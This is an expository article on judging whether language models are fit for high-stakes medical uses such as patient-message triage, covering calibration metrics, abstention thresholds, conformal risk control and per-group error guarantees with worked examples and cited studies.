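# Deciding High-Stakes Uses of Language Models from Calibration and Uncertainty Evaluations

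## The decision to deploy and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that generates text one word fragment (a token) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Such models can pass medical licensing examinations, but their wrong answers sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. Researchers therefore measure not only accuracy but also how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how often it declines to answer, and how certain the answer key is. A hospital, regulator or developer can use these measurements to decide which tasks to give a model and who should supervise it. The richest evidence comes from medicine, where many cases have no single agreed answer.

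### Four uses of one model

Take a hospital that receives several hundred written messages a day from patients and wants to know which of them need care the same day. It could leave the model out altogether. It could have the model draft an assessment, which a nurse reads and corrects before anything happens. It could let the model answer some messages itself and pass the rest to the nurse. Or it could let the model handle every message alone. (Regulators and hospitals have finer gradings of autonomy than this.)

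The same model, with the same test scores, can be a sensible choice for one of these uses and a dangerous one for another, because the safeguards differ. When the model only drafts replies, the nurse is the safeguard, and safety depends on how often the draft is wrong and the nurse misses the error. Testing the model alone can't measure that. When the model answers some messages and passes on the rest, safety depends on which ones it answers. When it works alone, every error reaches a patient because nobody checks the replies first.

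Suppose two models are each right on 90% of messages. If one makes most of its errors when its confidence is low, the hospital can send its low-confidence messages to the nurse and let the model answer the others. This arrangement doesn't work for the other model if its errors are among its most confident answers, because the nurse would not see them.

A useless program can also have high accuracy. If 10 patients in 100 are ill, a program that calls everyone well is right 90% of the time but finds none of the ill patients. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a risk model (not a language model) that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women and counted a probability of 10% or more as grounds for advanced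 surgery. ADNEX classified 79% of the women correctly. Its 184 errors were 164 benign tumours flagged for advanced surgery and 20 missed cancers. The 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a benign tumour flagged for surgery, which is a cost ratio of nine to one.

ADNEX had also underestimated risk in this group, where 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to correct this. The adjusted model detected a larger share of the cancers but was less accurate, so anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the one that underestimated risk.

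### Two quantities called confidence

A confidence score is a number, stated by the model or computed from its outputs, meant to express how likely the model's answer is to be right. Some medical studies instead use the term for the probability that the patient has a particular condition.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older open models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. They took the percentage in the reply as the probability of the diagnosis and called it "verbalized confidence". Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had nine models answer some 2,500 multiple-choice examination questions and rate their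 confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A reply of 10% to the first prompt is a fairly confident prediction that the patient does not have sepsis, whereas a reply of 10 to the second means that the chosen answer is probably wrong.

On a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer also gives the probability of the condition, so 90% confidence in "not ill" means a 10% probability of illness. With more than two possible answers, confidence in the top answer is not enough to work out the probability of each of the others. A model may be 70% confident that a patient should see a doctor this week, but the hospital also needs to know how the other 30% divides between "stay at home" and "go to the emergency department". The probability of the condition can matter even when the top answer stays the same. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with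 Large Language Models* (2025), cancer is the leading diagnosis at a probability of either 0.91 or 0.54, but the two probabilities call for different actions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. In the usual example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Likewise, 20% of patients given a 20% risk of a disease should turn out to have it.

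A reliability diagram shows this. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by score, then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis against the observed share on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) explains that the observed share can be either the share of cases that had the condition or the share of answers that were correct, so a reader has to check which one a given diagram shows. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far off the diagonal may be based on only four patients.

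Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed share in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$.

Discrimination is how well scores rank ill patients above well ones or, for confidence in answers, right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Studies mean different things by confidence. Gao and colleagues report how well scores separate ill patients from well ones, while Bentegeac and colleagues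 report how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.8 in one study is not comparable with 0.8 in the other.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but doctors following the output would then advise even the women at the highest risk against advanced surgery.

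The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values of this metric are better. Studies of language models often report it next to ECE as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on discrimination.

### Two models and 100 patients

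These measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients are ill. Model A gives every patient a 10% probability of illness, while Model B gives the ill patients 60% and the well patients 50%.

| | Score for the 10 ill | Score for the 90 well | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 0.49 | 1 | 0.241 |

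Model A is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the patients with a score of 10% are ill, but its scores are useless for telling which patients those are. Model B's scores are off by 40 percentage points for the tenth of patients who are ill and by 50 points for the rest, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.49. Yet a hospital that treated everyone Model B scored above 55% would treat every ill patient and no healthy ones. Model A still ranks above Model B on both ECE and the Brier score.

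The Brier score can be taken apart to show why. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the standard decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the scores and the observed rates, so a large value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed rates in the bins spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on how common the illness is, and in this group it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. B's score is 0.241 − 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.241, all of it from miscalibration.

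Miscalibration is often repairable. With enough past cases whose outcomes are known, the hospital could replace B's 60% with 100% and its 50% with 0%, and B's Brier score would fall to zero. Relabelling can't help A, because it gives ill and well patients the same score. But B's advantage depends on having those past cases. Without them, nobody would know to put the threshold at 55%, and a hospital that took B's percentages at face value and treated everyone at 10% or above, as in the ADNEX example, would treat all 100 patients. A patient reading "50%" at home would also be badly misled, since B gives that score only to people who are well.

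ECE also depends on how the evaluator bins the scores. With five bins of equal width, B's two scores would fall into the same bin, which would have an average score of 51% and an illness rate of 10%. B's ECE would drop to 0.41, though the model is the same.

The study by Gao and colleagues includes something close to model A. In one method, they asked the model whether the patient had the disease and used the probability it assigned to the token for "yes". Every probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and the average AUROC was about 0.5. On sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, the method still reached an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier that ranked patients better. On heart failure, which 11% had, its ECE was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other. The method seems to have done well on sepsis mainly because its near-constant output roughly matched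 the disease's high prevalence.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested language models on clinical questions and found a milder counterpart to Model B. The smallest model got only about 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right, and its overall calibration was among the worst. But its uncertainty scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the larger models' scores separated theirs.

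Good discrimination and calibration would not settle whether to deploy a model. Van Calster and colleagues say that they are not enough to conclude that a model is fit to guide surgery, because neither measure accounts for the harm that errors cause.

### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

Abstention means the model declines to give an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) treats it as a range of behaviour, from a plain "I don't know" to a partial abstention, in which the model says it doesn't know but guesses anyway. Evaluators have to decide how to count partial abstentions, and a patient may well hear only the guess. Deferral means the case goes to a person. In a hospital, an abstention can trigger a deferral, but in a phone app it may leave the user without an answer.

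Most systems of this kind work by a decision threshold, the probability or confidence above which the system acts or releases an answer. Two numbers then describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If the model answers 70 of 100 messages and gets 7 wrong, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 10%. With a stricter threshold it might answer 40 and get 1 wrong, for a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 2.5%. Neither number covers the other 60 messages, and whether the nurse has time for them is a question about the hospital. (Testoni and Calixto also use "coverage" in an unrelated sense, for how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one.)

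A system can always look safer by answering less, so a fair comparison fixes coverage, the share of questions answered, and compares the errors, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does. How much a model can answer at a tolerable error rate depends heavily on the confidence score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B, a small open model, could answer under 1% of a set of science questions at a 10% error rate when the score was based on the average likelihood of the answer's tokens. It could answer 46% when the score came from a second step in which the model checked its own answer. The same change of score helped much less on another question set.

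Handing off the right number of cases is not enough either, because a model can hand off the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version could solve 81.8% of a set of mathematics problems and kept 82.4%, almost exactly the right number. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, slightly fewer than if it had kept every problem.

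### What counts as the right answer

All of these measures compare the model's output with a reference label, the answer that the evaluation treats as correct. Bentegeac and colleagues took their labels from the examination's answer key, and Gao and colleagues took theirs from physicians who reviewed the patients' charts. Where experts differ, the label is often the majority view, and expert agreement is the share of experts who chose it. If six of ten clinicians would see a patient today and four would wait until next week, the label records only "today". A model that answers "next week" then counts as wrong, just as it would if all ten clinicians had chosen "today".

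Some of that disagreement comes from missing facts. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey of 32 primary care clinics in the United States in which 13.6% of consultations lacked clinical information. Uncertainty is reducible if more information about the case, such as a blood result or the answer to one more question, would remove it, and irreducible if it would remain even with all the obtainable information. Machine-learning papers use a similar pair of terms, epistemic and aleatoric, but the two pairs correspond only roughly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, "epistemic" refers to how reliable the model's own estimate is and "aleatoric" to overlap between the diagnoses. A missing blood test can cause that overlap, so aleatoric uncertainty in this sense can be reducible, since the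 hospital can still order the test.

A confidence score of 60% may reflect either kind of uncertainty, and the sensible response depends on which. If one more question would settle the case, asking it may be better than answering or deferring. If nothing would settle it, the nurse who receives the message is no more likely to be right than the model, but she can judge which risk to take and plan to check on the patient later.

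## Theory: when a model should answer and when a person should decide

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model gives each incoming message a probability $p$ that the patient needs care the same day, and the hospital can either call the patient in or leave the message for routine handling. Calling in someone who could have waited is a false positive and costs $C_{FP}$. Leaving someone who needed care is a false negative and costs $C_{FN}$. A correct decision costs nothing extra. Calling the patient in is a mistake only if the patient could have waited, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving the message has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The first is smaller when

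$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a price on a missed emergency. Of the patients right at the threshold, ten in eleven could have waited, because a ratio of ten to one means the hospital accepts ten unnecessary appointments to catch one emergency. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the ratio implied by a triage model's choices.

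*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for a different decision, whether to trust an answer a language model has already produced. It assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the answer can be right or wrong and the system can release or withhold it. The threshold depends only on two differences between those values, which are how much the user gains when the system withholds a wrong answer instead of releasing it, and how much the user gains when it releases a right answer instead of withholding it. If the first gain is nine times the second, the system should release answers only above 90% confidence.

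### Adding the option to defer

Besides these two choices, the model can leave the decision to a nurse. C. K. Chow analysed this third option, called rejection, in 1970 while working on machines that recognise printed characters and other patterns. Rejection has a drawback, which in a hospital is that it takes up the nurse's time.

In the simplest version, the model either answers a message or passes it to a nurse, and $p$ is its confidence that its answer is right. Suppose a nurse review counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong answer as a loss of 20. Answering then has an expected loss of $20(1-p)$, and passing the message on has a loss of 1. The model should answer only if $20(1-p) < 1$, which means its confidence must be above 95%.

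That calculation assumes a nurse who never errs. If she is wrong on 5% of the messages she reviews, deferring costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, and the threshold falls to 90%. In general, the model should answer when

$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}} - \text{reviewer's error rate}$$

The formula should use the nurse's error rate on the messages the model passes to her, which are probably harder than average. If she gets 30% of them wrong, the threshold should be 65%. A hospital that instead used her overall error rate of 5% would set the threshold at 90% and send her many messages that the model would answer better than she would.

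Confidence in the answer is also too crude a guide when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose an unnecessary appointment has a loss of 1, a missed emergency has a loss of 10, and a review by a nurse who is always right has a loss of 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of an emergency, calling the patient in has a lower expected loss than a review when $1-p < 0.5$, which means $p$ is above 50%. Leaving the message has a lower expected loss than a review when $10p < 0.5$, which means $p$ is below 5%. The nurse reviews everything in between. The model therefore needs 95% confidence to tell a patient to wait but only 50% to tell a patient to come in, so a single confidence threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two answers. The range sent to the nurse shrinks as the loss from a review rises, and it disappears once that loss exceeds 10/11, the highest expected loss of the better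 automatic choice.

### What calibration saves

All of these thresholds are probabilities. If a model's scores are calibrated, the hospital can work out the threshold from its costs and apply it to the scores as they stand. (It still needs cases with known outcomes to establish that the scores are calibrated.)

Calibration alone doesn't make the threshold useful. Model A from the earlier example gives all 100 patients a score of 10%. If a missed illness counts ten times as much as an unnecessary appointment, the threshold is 1/11, which is below 10%, so the hospital calls everyone in. This is the best it can do with these scores, since 90 unnecessary appointments count for less than ten missed illnesses (90 against 100), but it could have reached the same policy without a model.

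Model B, which ranked the patients perfectly but gave badly wrong probabilities, needed past cases to set its threshold. Subramani and colleagues give a similar example for confidence in answers. Half of a model's answers are right, and a confidence estimator gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. A threshold of 0.5 releases all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.9, which suits a riskier task, releases nothing, even though the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who had checked a few dozen answers could see that every answer scored 0.75 was right and lower the threshold. When scores rank poorly, moving the threshold changes only how many messages the model answers, because the answered ones contain about as many errors as the rest.

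How much miscalibration hurts depends on the threshold. Subramani and colleagues rate a confidence estimator by the share it captures of the benefit that perfect knowledge of the right answers would bring, averaged over six models. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, the models' raw probabilities captured 0.90 of that benefit when the threshold was below one third, but only 0.54 when it was above two thirds. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, raised the second figure to 0.80 and barely changed the first. On a set of tasks that required the model to call software tools, the raw probabilities captured 0.28 at low thresholds and 0.80 at high ones. The results differ probably because the raw scores were too high on MMLU and too low on the tool tasks. Overconfidence is harmful at high thresholds, which high-stakes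 uses require.

A system can score high on this scale without answering. In the example with 0.75 and 0.25, an estimator that withholds every answer at a threshold of 0.9 still scores 0.9, and so does one that assigns 0.5 to everything.

### Risk–coverage curves

A hospital that doesn't trust its model's confidence scores as probabilities can count the errors the model would have made above each threshold. Suppose the model makes 200 errors on 1,000 messages. If the messages are sorted from highest to lowest confidence and split into quarters, the quarters contain 10, 20, 50 and 120 errors.

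| Messages answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Share of all messages answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25% | 10 | 4% | 1% |
| 500 | 50% | 30 | 6% | 3% |
| 750 | 75% | 80 | 10.7% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20% | 20% |

Plotting the fourth column against the second gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. A useless score would give a flat line at 20%. The better the score identifies errors, the lower the left side of the curve.

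The hospital can choose a point on it in two ways. It can set the highest error rate it will tolerate and have the model answer as many messages as that allows, or it can set the number of messages the nurse has time to review and accept the resulting error rate. If the nurse can review 250 messages in every 1,000, the model in the table has to answer the other 750, and about one answer in nine will be wrong. A hospital that wants at most 4% of answers to be wrong needs a nurse who can review 750 messages in every 1,000. If no threshold meets both limits, the hospital needs a better model, more nurses or a narrower task.

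The area under the curve summarises it in one number, lower being better:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

where $r(c)$ is the error rate among answers at coverage $c$. In the table the average of the four error rates, about 10%, is a rough version of it. The area is handy for comparing confidence scores in research, but it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels at which no hospital would run the model. A hospital that will answer about a quarter of its messages should compare models at a coverage of 25%.

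A model may have a lower curve because it gives more right answers, even if it is no better at choosing which cases to withhold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects by comparing TruthRL, a method that trains the model itself to abstain, with an external threshold on the original model at the same coverage. Of the questions TruthRL withheld, 84.3% were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

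The external threshold is also easier to adjust. The hospital can move it the same day it revises its costs or hires another nurse, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

### How many cases it takes to certify a threshold

An error rate measured on a test set is an estimate. Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold, collects 300 new messages that the model answers at that threshold, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $q$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-q)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1%. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate among answers is at most 1%. In general, if $n$ cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three.

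When the sample contains errors, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper bound on the error rate. For $k$ errors among $n$ answered cases, the bound is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors. Three errors in 300 answers give an observed rate of 1%, but an upper bound of about 2.6%. The hospital needs about 475 answered cases to bring the bound down to 1% if there is one error, and about 775 if there are three.

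Only answered cases count, so at 25% coverage someone has to label about 1,200 messages to get 300 answers, unless the hospital labels only the messages above the threshold. A hospital that can tolerate a 10% error rate needs only 29 error-free answers to certify that rate.

The calculation holds for one threshold that the hospital chose before looking at the data. If it tries ten thresholds on the same 300 cases and keeps the one that looks best, a bad threshold has ten chances to pass by luck. The standard remedy is the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the attempts. With ten attempts, each must pass at 0.5%, and the number of error-free answers needed to certify an error rate of at most 1% rises from 299 to 528. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a procedure that limits this increase by trying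 fewer thresholds. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence and searches for the threshold by repeated halving, so with 1,000 cases it tries about ten thresholds instead of 1,000.

The hospital can also avoid the correction by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from stricter to looser, and stopping at the first one that fails. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The first threshold has to be loose enough to yield a few hundred answers, or it will fail for lack of data.

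### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods set the threshold and provide the guarantee in one procedure, without assumptions about the model or the shape of the data distribution. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends them to a broad class of losses. The hospital would apply the procedure as follows.

1. Collect $n$ labelled messages of the kind the model will meet, none of which played a part in building the model or its confidence score.
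2. Define a loss. Here $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the model, at confidence threshold $\lambda$, answers message $i$ and gets it wrong. It is 0 if the answer is right or the message goes to the nurse. Call the largest possible loss $B$, which is 1 here.
3. For each threshold, compute the average loss $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ over the $n$ messages.
4. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition in this formula, where $\alpha$ is the rate the hospital will tolerate:

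$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The procedure guarantees that the expected loss on the next message is at most $\alpha$. With the 1,000 messages in the table and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the condition becomes $(k+1)/1001 \le 0.01$, where $k$ is the number of messages answered wrongly, so at most nine wrong answers are allowed. Answering the top 250 messages produced ten, so the threshold has to be slightly stricter.

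If a threshold keeps the average loss over the new message and the other $n$ at or below $\alpha$, and the new message is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. The hospital doesn't yet know the loss on the new message, so it assumes the worst, $B$, which gives the second term. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

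The argument needs the new message to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information and the new one could as well have been in the test set. The loss must be bounded and must never rise as the threshold rises. The loss used here meets that condition, because a stricter threshold can only turn a wrong answer into a deferral. The strictest setting must also be safe, which it is if the hospital can send everything to the nurse. (A technical condition, continuity from the right, rarely matters in practice.)

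As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, this guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as new cases. The hospital has only one calibration set, and the error rate with that set may be above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, limiting the average share of each polyp that the model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, over 40% of the splits exceeded 10%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold should use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead. For a threshold fixed in advance, that bound would allow four wrongly answered messages in 1,000, rather than nine.

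### Errors among all cases and errors among answers

The loss in that example counts wrong answers as a share of all messages, including the ones the nurse handled. A 1% limit on that share allows up to 4% of the model's answers to be wrong if it answers 25% of the messages, and up to 20% at a coverage of 5%. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise "errors in under 1% of cases" for a product that gives wrong answers to almost one in five of the patients it answers.

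Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the first quantity marginal deployment risk and the second selective deployment risk. They recommend marginal risk when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and selective risk when the user wants only low-risk cases to get an automatic answer. A hospital needs the marginal risk to estimate how many patients the model will harm in a month. The selective risk matters to a patient who has just received an answer, and it seems the better one to require for unsupervised use.

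The error rate among answered cases is also harder to guarantee. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the rate's denominator, the number of answered cases, which is random. Standard conformal risk control avoids this problem by certifying the loss over all cases. The error rate among answers also does not always fall as the threshold rises. If the model answers ten messages and gets one wrong, the rate is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes five of the right answers doubles it to 20%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore concludes that the standard theorem does not apply directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss is not monotone in the threshold.

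Work from 2026 offers several fixes with different drawbacks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the excess over the target is at most of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, where $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $n$ is the number of cases. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, and ignoring constants, this bound allows an excess of about seven percentage points, which is too loose to help someone aiming for 1%.

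Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets a tighter result by asking how much the chosen threshold depends on any single case. Sort the cases by confidence, remove one, choose the threshold again and note how many positions it has moved. Let $K$ be the largest such move. Accuracy among the answers is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

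With a target of 5%, 1,000 cases and an average $K$ of 5, the last term loosens the guarantee by about one percentage point. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when the scores rank answers reasonably well, and estimates it by resampling the data, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

Bai and Jin instead use the calibration data to compute a non-negative number $E$, called an e-value, for each new case, so that the expected value of the loss times $E$ is at most 1. If the system answers only when $E$ is at least $1/\alpha$, the loss on each answered case is at most $\alpha$ times the loss times $E$. The expected loss from answered cases is therefore at most $\alpha$, which proves the guarantee over all cases. To control the error rate among answers, they apply multiple hypothesis testing procedures to the e-values for a batch of cases. Their definition counts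 a batch with no answers as having no error. If each day's cases form a batch, a model that gives no answers on nine days in ten and is wrong in 10% of its answers on the tenth would have an average error rate of 1%.

A hospital that fixes one threshold in advance needs none of this, because the Clopper–Pearson bound on a fresh sample of answered cases already limits the error rate among answers.

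### Guarantees for each group

An overall error rate can hide a group for which the model does badly. If 5% of the answered messages come from patients for whom the model is wrong 20% of the time, and it is wrong 1% of the time for everyone else, the overall error rate is just under 2%. The 5% group accounts for one percentage point of that, but a hospital with a limit of 2% would still approve the model.

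The direct solution is to certify each group separately, but this requires a large ordinary sample when a group is small. Supporting a 1% bound on a group's error rate takes 300 error-free answers from that group. If the group makes up 5% of messages and the model answers all of them, an ordinary sample must contain 6,000 messages to supply 300 answers. If the model answers only a quarter of the group's messages, the sample must contain 24,000. Collecting messages specifically from the small group requires far fewer. Testing several groups also raises the chance that one passes by luck, so with five groups and a Bonferroni correction, each needs about 460 error-free answers.

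Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a way to do this with limited data. They arrange the cases in a tree, with everyone at the top and smaller groups below. Each group with at least 30 calibration cases gets its own threshold from the Clopper–Pearson bound, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. A question first meets the threshold of its own small group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the model's confidence doesn't reach it, the question moves up to the threshold for the larger group. Questions that move up are harder than average, so the method sets the upper thresholds using only such leftovers. (Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control and credit the Clopper–Pearson step to Angelopoulos and colleagues. The 2022 method uses the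 formula given above and controls an average.)

The experiment used three small open models and ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Questions were grouped by difficulty, the limit on errors among answers was 10%, and the data were randomly split into calibration and test halves 500 times. The table compares one threshold for all questions with the tree. A "violation" is a split in which the overall error rate in the test half exceeded 10%.

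| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, tree | Violations, one threshold | Violations, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold was supposed to fail in at most 5% of splits but failed about twice as often. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, which makes the bound loose, but a loose bound errs on the side of caution and would produce fewer violations. There are two more likely causes. Salem and colleagues chose the loosest passing threshold from 100 candidates without correcting for the search. The test half was also small, so its measured error rate could exceed 10% by chance even when the true rate was lower.

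The gap between one threshold and several widened when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. The single threshold broke the limit in 47% of splits for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for the three levels reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 11%. "Hard" here meant that the model had low confidence, which may have biased the test against a single threshold on confidence. But when difficulty was defined by a different model's scores, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits.

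Their most useful check weakens the case for their own method. The tree answers far fewer questions than the single threshold, so they tightened the threshold until it answered the same number, then compared the worst-off difficulty group under each method. For Qwen, that group exceeded the limit in 1% of splits under either method. The two methods were about equal in five of six comparisons, and the tree was somewhat better in the sixth (Gemma, with the changed mix), so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. The tree's contribution was to find a safe level of coverage without using the test data, but it withheld more answers than the limit required. Qwen's error rate among answers was 1.8%, against a permitted 10%, and more than a third of all questions went unanswered.

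On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than half of the questions wrong, and the method did not let them answer any. This result is correct but not very useful. A per-group limit on errors also doesn't give every group the same service. A group for which the model is less accurate gets fewer answers from it and waits more often, so a hospital should report coverage as well as errors for each group. These differences would have to be measured among real patients, because difficulty bins in a science quiz are weak evidence of their size.

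### Contested costs, reused data and unfamiliar cases

The calculation takes the harm of each error as given, but people disagree about it. A patient, a nurse and a hospital's finance director might judge a missed emergency to be 50, 10 and 5 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, which gives thresholds of 2%, 9% and 17%. Subramani and colleagues concede that the values behind their threshold are hard to set. The hospital can compute the decision for the whole range of ratios. If the model is worth using at every ratio from 5 to 50, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the answer changes within that range, the hospital needs to debate which ratio to use, and further testing of the model won't settle it. The burden of a review isn't constant either, because a nurse with 200 messages in her queue works more slowly, and probably less accurately, than one with 20.

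Corrections for multiple attempts only work if someone counts the attempts. A developer who fails the test, adjusts the prompt, and tries again on the same 300 cases has used those cases to design the system. If the fifth try then produces no errors, that result no longer supports a bound of 1%. The same problem arises when several teams tune against a shared test set without recording what they tried. The simplest protection is to test on a fresh sample and use it only once.

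All of the guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the test cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error rate can exceed its guaranteed limit by more as the statistical distance between the two grows. If 3 in 100 new messages are of a kind that the test set didn't contain, the share of messages answered wrongly can rise from the certified 1% to as much as 4%. When only the mix of cases has changed, the hospital can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. This correction requires an estimate of how the mix has changed, and it fails if the right answer to a given message has changed too, for instance because a new virus is spreading.

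The system can also change. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, the error rate among its answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold, fitted on answers to the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Switching to a more formal prompt did almost no harm. It would be hard to guess beforehand which change was dangerous, so a hospital should repeat the certification after any change to the prompt or the model.

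Random errors in the reference labels limit how low an error rate anyone can certify. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model will seem to be wrong about 5% of the time, and no amount of data will support a bound of 1%. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of their calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage under the single threshold dropped from 84.9% to 56.6%. With 10% flipped, it dropped to 8.5%. They count this as graceful behaviour because the system answered less and stayed within its error limit, which is right when the mistakes are random. But if the people who wrote the labels make the same mistakes as the model, those errors count as correct answers, and the certified error rate will be too low.

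## Benchmark studies of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy

The thresholds in the previous section require a confidence score for each answer. The five common ways to get one differ in how much they cost to run, how much access to the model they require, and how closely the score tracks accuracy.

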